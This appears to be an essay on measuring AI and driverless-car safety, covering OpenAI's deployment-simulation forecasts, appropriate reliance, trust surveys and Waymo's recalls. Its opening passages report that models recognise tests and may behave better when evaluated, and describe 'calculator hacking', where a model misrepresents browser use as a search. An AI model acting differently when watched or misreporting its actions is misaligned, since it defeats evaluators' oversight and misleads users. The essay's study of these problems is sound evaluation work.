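Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because of signs that it recognised when it was being tested.

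OpenAI replays real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts how many of the new replies contain misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, almost the same rate as for real traffic. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviour in actual use and compares the result with its forecast.

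Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked such forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 per 100,000 when the true rate was 10. In the largest miss for GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns but observed 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

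For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

The observed rates also have limits. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders for the forecasts and the real traffic, so if a grader missed half of all cases in both, the two rates would still agree. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

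OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurred once in a million messages would therefore be too rare to forecast, but it would still happen about 900 times a week if each of 900 million weekly users sent a single message.

Outside researchers, who can't replay private conversations, can use public ones instead. OpenAI tested this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outside researcher to notice if a company's published rate were ten times too low, provided both define the failure in the same way.

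## Measuring user trust

A system with a low failure rate can still serve people badly if they follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Companies and researchers often study this problem by measuring "trust". The word can refer to what people say, such as that they would feel comfortable in a driverless car, or to what they do, such as using a system, returning to it and accepting its advice. It can also mean that their reliance is warranted, because they accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

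Researchers call warranted reliance "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure it, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Only appropriate reliance bears directly on how well a system serves its users, because someone who tells a pollster that they distrust chatbots can still copy a chatbot's mistakes into their tax return.

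### Three users of the same system

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Ana accepts all 100. Ben checks the ones that look odd and accepts 70 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Cleo accepts 74 at random, which on average gives her about 59 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100 | 74 | 74 |
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 70 | 59 |
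| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Correct calls | 80 | 86 | 64 |

Ana has the highest acceptance rate, but Ben makes more correct calls and accepts a fifth as many errors. Ben and Cleo have the same acceptance rate but very different results. A company that reported only acceptance rates would rank Ana first, with Ben and Cleo tied.

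Ben's caution has a price, since he also throws away ten good answers. If accepting a wrong answer costs *w* and rejecting a right one costs *r*, then

*Ana's loss = 20w*

*Ben's loss = 4w + 10r*

Ben does better unless *r* is more than 1.6 times *w*. A missed error in a drug dose is usually far worse than a needless check, so Ben does better there. Checking a list of suggested headlines may not be worth his time.

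A more direct measure of judgement is the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. For Ben it is 87.5% − 20%, or 67.5 percentage points. For Ana and Cleo it is zero, because neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The 2026 review similarly argues that people who accept everything from an accurate system get good results but are merely complying, and that their results would get worse if the system did.

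### Survey questions, scales and behaviour

A single survey question is cheap, and pollsters can repeat it for years. But small changes in wording can produce very different answers. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) put many questions to the same 1,112 Americans in May:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| A driverless car is currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person | 7% |
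| Widespread driverless cars would reduce deaths and injuries | 21% |
| They would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in one | 29% |
| They have ridden in one, or definitely or probably would want to | 36% |

Any of these could appear in a headline as the share of Americans who trust driverless cars.

Wording can affect the answers even to a factual question. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that 10% of adults told Gallup in October 2025 that they had ridden in a driverless car. Four months later, Pew Research Center (2026) found 5%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and a person who took one ride on holiday might well say no.

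Survey results also depend on who answers. Some surveys cover all adults and others only drivers or car owners, and a poll of San Francisco voters is weak evidence of what people who have never seen a robotaxi think.

Scales with several items reduce the influence of any one item's wording. In the best known, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7, such as that it is reliable or that it is deceptive. Researchers usually reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all twelve. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested whether the scale measures one thing or two, and found support for treating trust and distrust separately. If they are separate, the average can mislead, because a person who thinks a system is very capable but suspects its maker's motives may score high on both and end up near the middle, like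 someone with no strong view.

Comparing users with non-users on a trust scale is also difficult. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found that trust had two dimensions before use and three after, so the final scale has different statements for each stage. The same total score could mean different things for users and non-users.

Behaviour is better evidence of reliance than either kind of questionnaire. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI system more followed its recommendations more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Different behaviours also don't always go together. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) had people plan events and let them ask an AI for advice. Those who thought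 it would help asked more often, but that belief had little to do with how closely they followed the advice. People who used such tools more often in ordinary life followed it more closely.

Few of those participants checked the AI's answers, and they apparently did not realise that it had left information out. An app that logged their behaviour would record them as satisfied users. To find out whether their reliance was appropriate, researchers also need to know which answers were right, which is much easier in an experiment than in real use.

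### Whether explanations help

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was correct 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw two further AI assessments, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

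| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap (points) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the odds of a right decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly no effect to 33%. But the gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice hardly changed. Explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more, and because the AI was right three times out of four, this improved their decisions. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same extra agreement would have made their decisions worse.

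More worryingly, people accepted the overall advice more readily when the separate assessments of the photograph and the specifications agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. When the two assessments disagreed, people behaved much as they would have without seeing them.

Every group also did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. About two-thirds of the decisions to override the AI were mistakes. In the earlier example, Ben beats Ana only because he is good at spotting errors, and most of these participants were not. For users like them, a higher acceptance rate can improve the average result but leave them just as vulnerable when the system fails.

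The participants were ordinary car buyers who received a fixed payment however well they did. People spending their own money might check more carefully. Still, the result fits earlier work that Mishra and colleagues cite. One analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Another found that AI advice improved performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

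### Stated confidence and published accuracy

A published accuracy figure helps people decide whether to use a system at all, but not which of its answers to reject. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people followed a model more when told it was more accurate, but the effect shrank once they had watched it perform.

A confidence label on each answer could be more useful. Suppose the system with 80 right answers out of 100 marks 60 answers "sure", and 57 of those are right. It marks the other 40 "unsure", and 23 of those are right. A user who carefully checks only the unsure answers could catch 17 of the 20 errors with 40% of the work of checking every answer.

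Labels that show an AI's uncertainty help only if they are honest and people notice them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the wording of such labels with 404 people answering medical questions. When the AI said "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers any better. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

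Researchers have also tried making it harder for people to accept an AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. According to Mishra and colleagues, such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort, which users may not tolerate for long.

### What Americans say about driverless cars

Driverless cars need a different test of reliance because a passenger can't accept one turn and reject the next. The passenger only decides whether to ride, and choosing to ride is warranted if the ride is safer than the alternative.

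Surveys of how comfortable people are with self-driving cars give fairly similar results. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 23% of adults in Pew's February survey would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car and 71% would not. Batur and Pendyala, in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, found that 25% of 8,567 adults surveyed at about the same time were comfortable. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that fewer than one in four car owners were. Britons seem no more comfortable, since YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73% of them uneasy.

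People are more positive about AI in general than about AI transport systems. Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 53% of Americans had a favourable impression of AI and 40% an unfavourable one, whereas only about one in five respondents in Batur and Pendyala's survey trusted AI transport systems. But people can have a favourable impression of AI without taking any risk, and that impression may come from using a chatbot to write emails.

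Trust also depends on what people trust the system to do, so one overall trust score would hide important differences. JD Power found that 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food and 31% to carry children. In Los Angeles County, the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) found that 21% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in a driverless taxi, compared with 13% in an Uber or Lyft.

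### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more positive about them than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. The survey included only about 250 riders, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

People who already liked the idea of a driverless ride were more likely to book one, so the ride may not be what won them over. Pew's figures could arise even if riding changed nobody's mind, as long as very comfortable people were about nine times as likely as everyone else to have tried it. That is a large difference, but riders are an unusual group. Batur and Pendyala found that 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, against 3% of those with some college or an associate degree. YipitData (2026) found that people who took up Waymo averaged 22.8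 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, against 12.9 for Uber customers in the same cities who never had.

JD Power (2024) offers a better comparison. Confidence was 76% among robotaxi riders, 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% in the general population. Comparing riders with their neighbours reduces the gap from 56 points to 42, and it would probably shrink further if the neighbours matched the riders in age, education and interest in gadgets. Riding itself probably causes some of the gap, since 47% of riders in JD Power (2023) said they had gained trust during a ride. A robotaxi company could find out how much by offering free rides to randomly chosen residents.

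### Whether trust follows safety or headlines

On most survey questions, trust in driverless cars has not risen as Waymo's record has grown, which suggests that trust does not follow measured safety. James reports that the share of Americans who think roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in 2025. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over almost the same period. JD Power's confidence index rose only from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was 39 again in 2026, although the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% between 2024 and 2026.

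The mismatch between trust and safety is clearest in Los Angeles County, because Waymo is the only driverless taxi service there and has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. Only 9% of residents in the LABarometer survey rated driverless cars safe from accidents, compared with 27% for private cars. Some respondents may have been worried about other drivers rather than the driverless cars.

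Low trust is easier to defend in towns without robotaxis. People there may think of any company's vehicle when they hear "driverless car", and most companies have no comparable record. The public also seems to have noticed some improvement. In YouGov's May survey, 38% thought driverless cars were safer than five years earlier and 22% thought they were less safe.

Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) found more fear of self-driving cars a year before two fatal crashes than after them, although single crashes are the usual explanation for low trust. Fortune (2017) reported that AAA found 78% of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2017. *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) reports that the share was 63% in late 2017 and 73% in 2018, after several publicised crashes, including the two fatal ones. Fear therefore fell by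 15 points during 2017 and rose by 10 points after the crashes.

Later surveys also show no clear link between crashes and public trust. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that fear rose from 55% to 68% in the year to early 2023, months before the Cruise crash in San Francisco that October. The share who said they trusted such cars was 9% before that crash and, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, still 9% in the year after it. Crashes may well alarm people for a few weeks, but yearly surveys are too infrequent to show it, and they give little support to the idea that one crash does lasting damage to trust nationwide.

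Local experience may matter more. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that acceptance is greater in cities where Waymo operates. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters, republished by Mass Transit, found that 42% thought self-driving cars were a good thing and 18% had a negative view. The poll followed a power cut that left hundreds of Waymo taxis stuck in intersections. Opinion there could reflect convenience as much as safety, and San Franciscans may already have liked new technology.

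Safety isn't everyone's main objection to driverless taxis. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* describes a survey in which 42% of Americans stayed opposed even if assured that the cars were 100% safe. Some presumably didn't believe the assurance. Others may care more about jobs, a concern that even a very low crash rate wouldn't address. 59% of YouGov's respondents listed job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

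### Whether trust should count as success

The case for counting user trust among a system's results is that an unused system helps no one. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that without public acceptance, the technology may never deliver its safety benefits. For example, if a driverless service has 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers but replaces only 1% of their miles, it prevents 0.8% of crashes. A service with 30% fewer crashes per mile would prevent 6% if it replaced 20% of those miles.

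Stated trust is a poor substitute for data on actual use, which operators can collect directly. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

The main objection to trust as a goal is that a company can raise it without improving its product. Mishra and colleagues raised trust by showing people two assessments whose agreement meant nothing. A friendlier voice or an advertising campaign might also raise it, and would work equally well for a dangerous product. More trust isn't always safer either, because a driver who trusts driver-assistance software completely may stop watching the road.

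Defenders of trust measures can fairly reply that persuasion sometimes just corrects a mistake. If people in Los Angeles overestimate the danger of a driverless taxi, telling them its crash rate helps them, and their trust ought to rise. But salesmanship also raises measured trust, which makes it hard to distinguish from correction.

An experiment could test whether a company's proposed message informs people or only makes them more trusting. Researchers would present one system with a good record and one with a poor record, each to randomly chosen people, with or without the message filled in with that system's true figures. If the message informs people, it should make them more willing to use the good system and less willing to use the poor one. If they become more willing to use both, the message is only making them more trusting.

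## What a good safety record does not show

Waymo reported in 2026 that its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That year it also issued four safety recalls, each covering thousands of cars. Federal regulators investigated its cars for passing stopped school buses, and told driverless car companies to stop obstructing emergency crews. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

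These facts are compatible because the 82% figure covers only injuries on city streets. Regulators acted mostly on dangerous behaviour that had not yet injured anyone, and much of it happened on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. The table lists the four recalls, plus an earlier one that regulators are re-examining.

| Waymo decided or filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | What prompted the recall |
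|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop arm out | A rising rate of such events; no collisions |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | One empty car |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | At least 13 cases in April and May |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | 11 incidents in October and November; no collisions |
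| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | One collision |

### Fixes that did not hold

Waymo had already tried to fix the freeway problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes five events in Phoenix on April 19 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began to resume it on June 25, and had installed new software in every driverless car by June 29.

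Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026) counts eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for closed lanes, and the DMV had set no date for lifting the ban.

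It is also unclear whether the school-bus fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if somebody sees or films the violation and the police follow up.

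### Danger before harm

Eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. Even if each incident had an independent 24% chance of causing a collision, all eleven would end without one about one time in 20. California had good reason to act before a car hit a road worker.

The danger from the eleven incursions would hardly show in a crash rate. Waymo's fleet probably drove about 20 million miles between October 1 and November 9. At its usual rate on city streets, it would have had about 13 injury crashes over that distance. If one in ten incursions injured somebody, the eleven would have added about one more injury crash.

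Some harm doesn't involve a crash. If a stalled driverless taxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in any crash database. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, complained in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move driverless cars.

A car that stops whenever it is unsure may have an excellent crash record and still cause trouble. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of caution in the open-source driving program they tested. They graded caution separately because their pass mark depended only on collisions. The program passed the test in which a car cut in front of it, but overreacted in about 81% of cases. It also passed the crosswalk test, but in 71% of cases it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had crossed before moving off.

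### Other roads and other weather

Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers on surface streets in five areas, none of which has long snowy winters. The results may not carry over to freeways. Of the 841 injury crashes it says its taxis avoided, 389, or 46%, were collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Freeways have almost no intersections, so a large part of that advantage would not apply there. A crash at 65 mph also involves about 4.7 times as much energy as one at 30 mph.

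A safety record from one city does not reliably predict the record in another. Jang modelled how an insurer might predict Waymo's crash rate in a new city. Under a common default assumption about how much cities differ, the predictions ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang had to assume smaller differences to get usable predictions. Jang also tried giving more weight to records from cities with similar roads and traffic. The study had data from four cities, and Jang estimated that Waymo would have to operate in about twelve before anyone could show that this weighting improved the predictions.

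Operators can respond to a weakness by avoiding the conditions that expose it. After one of its cars drove into floodwater in April, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, but it leaves some of the most dangerous miles to human drivers, whose crashes on those miles count in the human baseline. Waymo's advantage over human drivers can therefore grow a little even if its cars drive no better than before.

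### Who bears the risk

As Koopman argues, an average can improve while one group's risk rises. Waymo's taxis had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. Suppose five of those 93 would have involved children near schools, and all seven of the taxis' crashes did. There would then be 40% more injury crashes involving those children with the taxis than with human drivers, even though there were 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes overall.

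There is no evidence that this happened, but at least one of the taxis' crashes involved a child near a school. In the January collision in Santa Monica that NHTSA is investigating, the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. Breaking the figures down by age would help, but the taxis would have to drive many more miles to provide enough data for each age group.

The people at risk are also not always the people who benefit. A passenger in a self-driving taxi chooses to ride and gets a lift in return, but a road worker nearby gets no such benefit and didn't agree to the risk. A regulator can therefore reasonably object to putting that worker in danger, even if the service reduces injuries overall.

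### More driving

A lower crash rate per mile reduces injuries only if the number of miles doesn't grow too much. Waymo's advantage is large enough to survive its taxis' empty driving, but a weaker competitor's might not be. Suppose its taxis crash 20% less often per mile than human drivers, and one drives three empty miles to collect a passenger who wants to go five. Those eight miles carry as much risk as 6.4 human-driven miles:

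*8 × (1 − 0.20) = 6.4*

That is 28% more than if the passenger had driven the five miles, so the competitor would increase the number of crashes despite having a lower crash rate than human drivers.

### When the software changes

A software release can change how every car in a fleet drives within weeks, while a human driver's habits change slowly. Jang therefore treats each release as a sudden change in risk. Because of these releases, most of a long safety record describes software that is no longer in use.

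Suppose a new release has driven 5 million miles, which takes Waymo's whole fleet about ten days. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, so they would have had about one:

*0.21 × 5 = 1.05*

Under the Poisson model, a release exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 35% chance (*e^(−1.05)*) of no such crash. The next table gives the same calculation for other releases.

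| True rate of the new release | Serious crashes expected in 5 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Waymo's record so far | 0.06 | 95% |
| Five times Waymo's record | 0.28 | 76% |
| Same as human drivers | 1.05 | 35% |
| Twice as high as human drivers | 2.1 | 12% |

We would therefore expect a clean start from a good release, but also from one five times worse than its predecessor. By the rule of three, the whole fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take nearly a month, to show with 95% confidence that a release is no worse than human drivers. A release as bad as human drivers would cause about three serious crashes in that time.

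Injury crashes of any severity give an earlier warning. In 5 million miles, Waymo's cars would have three or four at their usual rate, while a software release as dangerous as human drivers would have about 19, an obvious increase. Eight or more would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm, because the old software would have that many only about 2% of the time. But smaller increases are harder to detect, and a release with twice the old injury rate would set off the alarm only about 36% of the time.

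A software release can introduce a danger that no crash count would detect. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, led to no collisions. The software already had a feature to avoid holding up buses, and a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case occurred on September 22, days after most of the fleet got the new software. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more common, and began installing a correction on November 5.

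A new release usually shares most of its code, developers and tests with the last one, so a long run of good releases is a reason to expect another. But the strength of this evidence depends on the number of releases, however far each has driven. After 20 good releases in a row, the chance of a bad one could still be as high as 14%.

### The same fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but cars with identical software can all misread the same sign. In its recall reports on how its cars handled school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

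The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, but those in the construction-zone report were not. The report lists 13 events between April 11 and May 18, about one every three days. At that rate, the chance of seven independent events on any given day would be less than one in ten million. Seven cars entered closed lanes on May 18 because they met similar conditions and made the same error.

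A long safety record can be misleading when a single failure can affect many systems at once. Suppose two fleets each average ten serious crashes a year over the long run. Fleet A has ten in a typical year. Fleet B has five, plus a 1% chance each year of a failure that causes 500 at once, perhaps through a faulty update or a cyberattack. Fleet B has a 95% chance of going five years without such a failure. It would then look about twice as safe as Fleet A, although the two are equally dangerous on average.

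Making Fleet B larger wouldn't reveal the difference. Ten times as many cars would have ten times as many ordinary crashes, so we could estimate the ordinary crash rate more precisely. But the fleet would still have only one chance of a disaster each year, and a disaster might cause 5,000 crashes instead of 500. Waymo's 271 million miles are strong evidence about everyday driving, but they provide only a few years of evidence about events that could affect every car at once.

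The failures so far, such as the taxis stranded by San Francisco's power cut and Apollo Go's stoppage in Wuhan, have been much milder. Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a small part of the fleet first. If an update would cause 500 crashes across Fleet B, installing it on 1% of the cars might cause only five before the company stopped the rollout. But this doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a flood or a power cut, because every car may have it by then.

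### Disengagement reports and rewarded measures

A measure often becomes less useful once people are rewarded for improving it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. For example, from the mid-2010s California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning a takeover that followed a system failure or was needed for safety. Journalists then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

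Ranking companies by disengagement rate often meant little. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles and Waymo one per 13,219, so Baidu appeared to be ahead. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's figure is well inside it. The two companies also tested on different roads.

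A company could lower its count of takeovers without improving its software. It could test on easy streets, move its hardest tests to another state, tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, or class fewer takeovers as necessary for safety. In its report for 2018, Apple said it had been counting takeovers for any error, and had about one per mile. From July it counted only "important" disengagements, and had about one per 2,000 miles. Apple had a fair reason for the change, since many of the earlier takeovers had little to do with safety. But comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that the software had improved hugely.

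The reports also covered testing rather than commercial service, so they described a shrinking share of driving as driverless taxis spread. In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing them with reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. These are better measures of how a driverless service behaves, but companies could game some of them too. For example, a car that never braked hard would score well on the hard-braking measure, even if it should have braked for a child.

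Injury rates are harder to manipulate because hospitals, police and insurers keep records that the operator doesn't control. But an operator can still lower them by avoiding difficult roads, and a regulator who rewards only low crash rates will encourage cars that stop whenever they are unsure, even in front of fire engines.

### How well other measures predict harm

Near misses have the best evidence behind them as a substitute for crashes, at least for human drivers. The 100-Car study filmed people driving around Washington, DC, in the early 2000s. Guo, Klauer and colleagues analysed its 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in 2010 and found that the two tended to rise and fall together. Counting near-crashes instead of crashes narrows the margin of error from about 24% to 7%. However, near-crashes understated how much some factors, such as distraction, increased the risk of a crash. Nobody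 has shown publicly that the link is as strong for driverless cars.

Traffic violations are useful for finding faults, as when Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus problem, but much less useful for estimating injuries. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that people illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a year, and only a handful of children die as a result. A few dozen violations by Waymo would probably not have killed anyone, even if they were much more dangerous than average.

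Violations also need to be compared with those of human drivers and investigated for their causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin in January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four others then passed the bus. The car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. The Waymo car drove on, and another car followed. A count of violations would record one for Waymo but leave out the five other vehicles that passed the bus and the fact that a person made the final mistake.

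That doesn't excuse Waymo, whose service includes its remote workers, but it is a reason to find out how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at that rate before it decided on the 2025 recall, although the recall report doesn't give the figures.

Competency tests can find faults before anyone is in danger. Liu and colleagues found that the open-source program stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem. But the crash types covered by the 14 skills in their test made up only 63% of crashes in the surrounding county. No public study has compared test scores with later crash rates across several fleets. Such a study isn't yet feasible because too few operators publish their driverless mileage.

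Safety cases have a mixed record. Waymo checks that its software obeys traffic rules before release, yet it approved software that illegally passed school buses. It then found the fault within weeks through monitoring, which a good safety case should ensure. The freeway fix was a clearer failure, because Waymo judged its cars ready to return in June, but by November the DMV had concluded that earlier corrections hadn't worked.

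In both cases, people learned from watching the cars on real roads that the assurances were wrong. This is the best argument for keeping outcomes as the final check. A near-miss rate or a test score deserves trust only if fleets that do well on it go on to injure fewer people. Operators with enough data could check now whether the releases and cities with more near misses also had more injury crashes.

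Operators can't use outcomes to check how a system handles a disaster that might happen once in a century, because the first outcome would be the disaster itself. They have to rehearse it instead. They could simulate a city-wide power cut with thousands of driverless cars on the road, or cut the network connection to a group of cars on a closed track and count how many pull over without blocking the way.

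## Whether good results can replace an explanation

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it doesn't explain why a taxi brakes when it does. Some people think showing that a system works is enough to justify using it, as it is for a drug. Others think nobody should have to accept a decision that no one can explain.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transparency", which can mean several things. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives an example that helps to separate them, an Australian welfare scheme widely known as Robodebt. To find people who had claimed too much, its algorithm took a person's income for the year and assumed that they had earned it evenly. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, would seem to have earned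 A$1,000 a fortnight all along. They could then get a bill for benefits they had been entitled to. There are three things a claimant might want to know:

- How the system works: it averages income over the year.
- Why it made one decision: it credited this claimant with A$1,000 in a fortnight when they earned nothing.
- How it has performed: for example, what share of its debt notices were wrong.

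Outcome metrics measure only how well a system performs. Even if 95% of the debt notices had been right, a claimant would not have known whether their own was right, or which payslips would disprove it. Knowing the averaging rule was more useful to claimants, because once campaigns had publicised it, they could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. But knowing the rule isn't enough to work out how many people were wrongly billed, since that depends on how many have irregular incomes.

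Judging a system by its performance also requires the company to be open about its data, and Tesla hid mileage and crash descriptions. Some errors are found only when people understand a decision well enough to contest it, so the recorded error rate of an unexplained system may be too low.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such gaps in medical knowledge to argue against a general demand for explanations from medical AI. As Taylor (2023) summarises the argument in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doctors already follow many recommendations that have strong evidence but no good explanation, so it is misguided to demand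 an explanation of every automated recommendation.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes much more than the tumour, because they thought taking out more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. Researchers had reason to hope that high doses of beta-carotene would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because the people taking it with a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died more often.

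This is a strong argument, but it applies only to systems that have been through comparable trials, and few AI systems have. A drug also stays the same after its trial, while a developer can change a program overnight. And a trial supports using a program for the task and the kind of patient it covered, but a hospital may later use it for others.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also argues that current methods of explaining AI systems are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased. It recommends thorough testing instead of relying on explanations, including tests on data other than the developer's own, and warns against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

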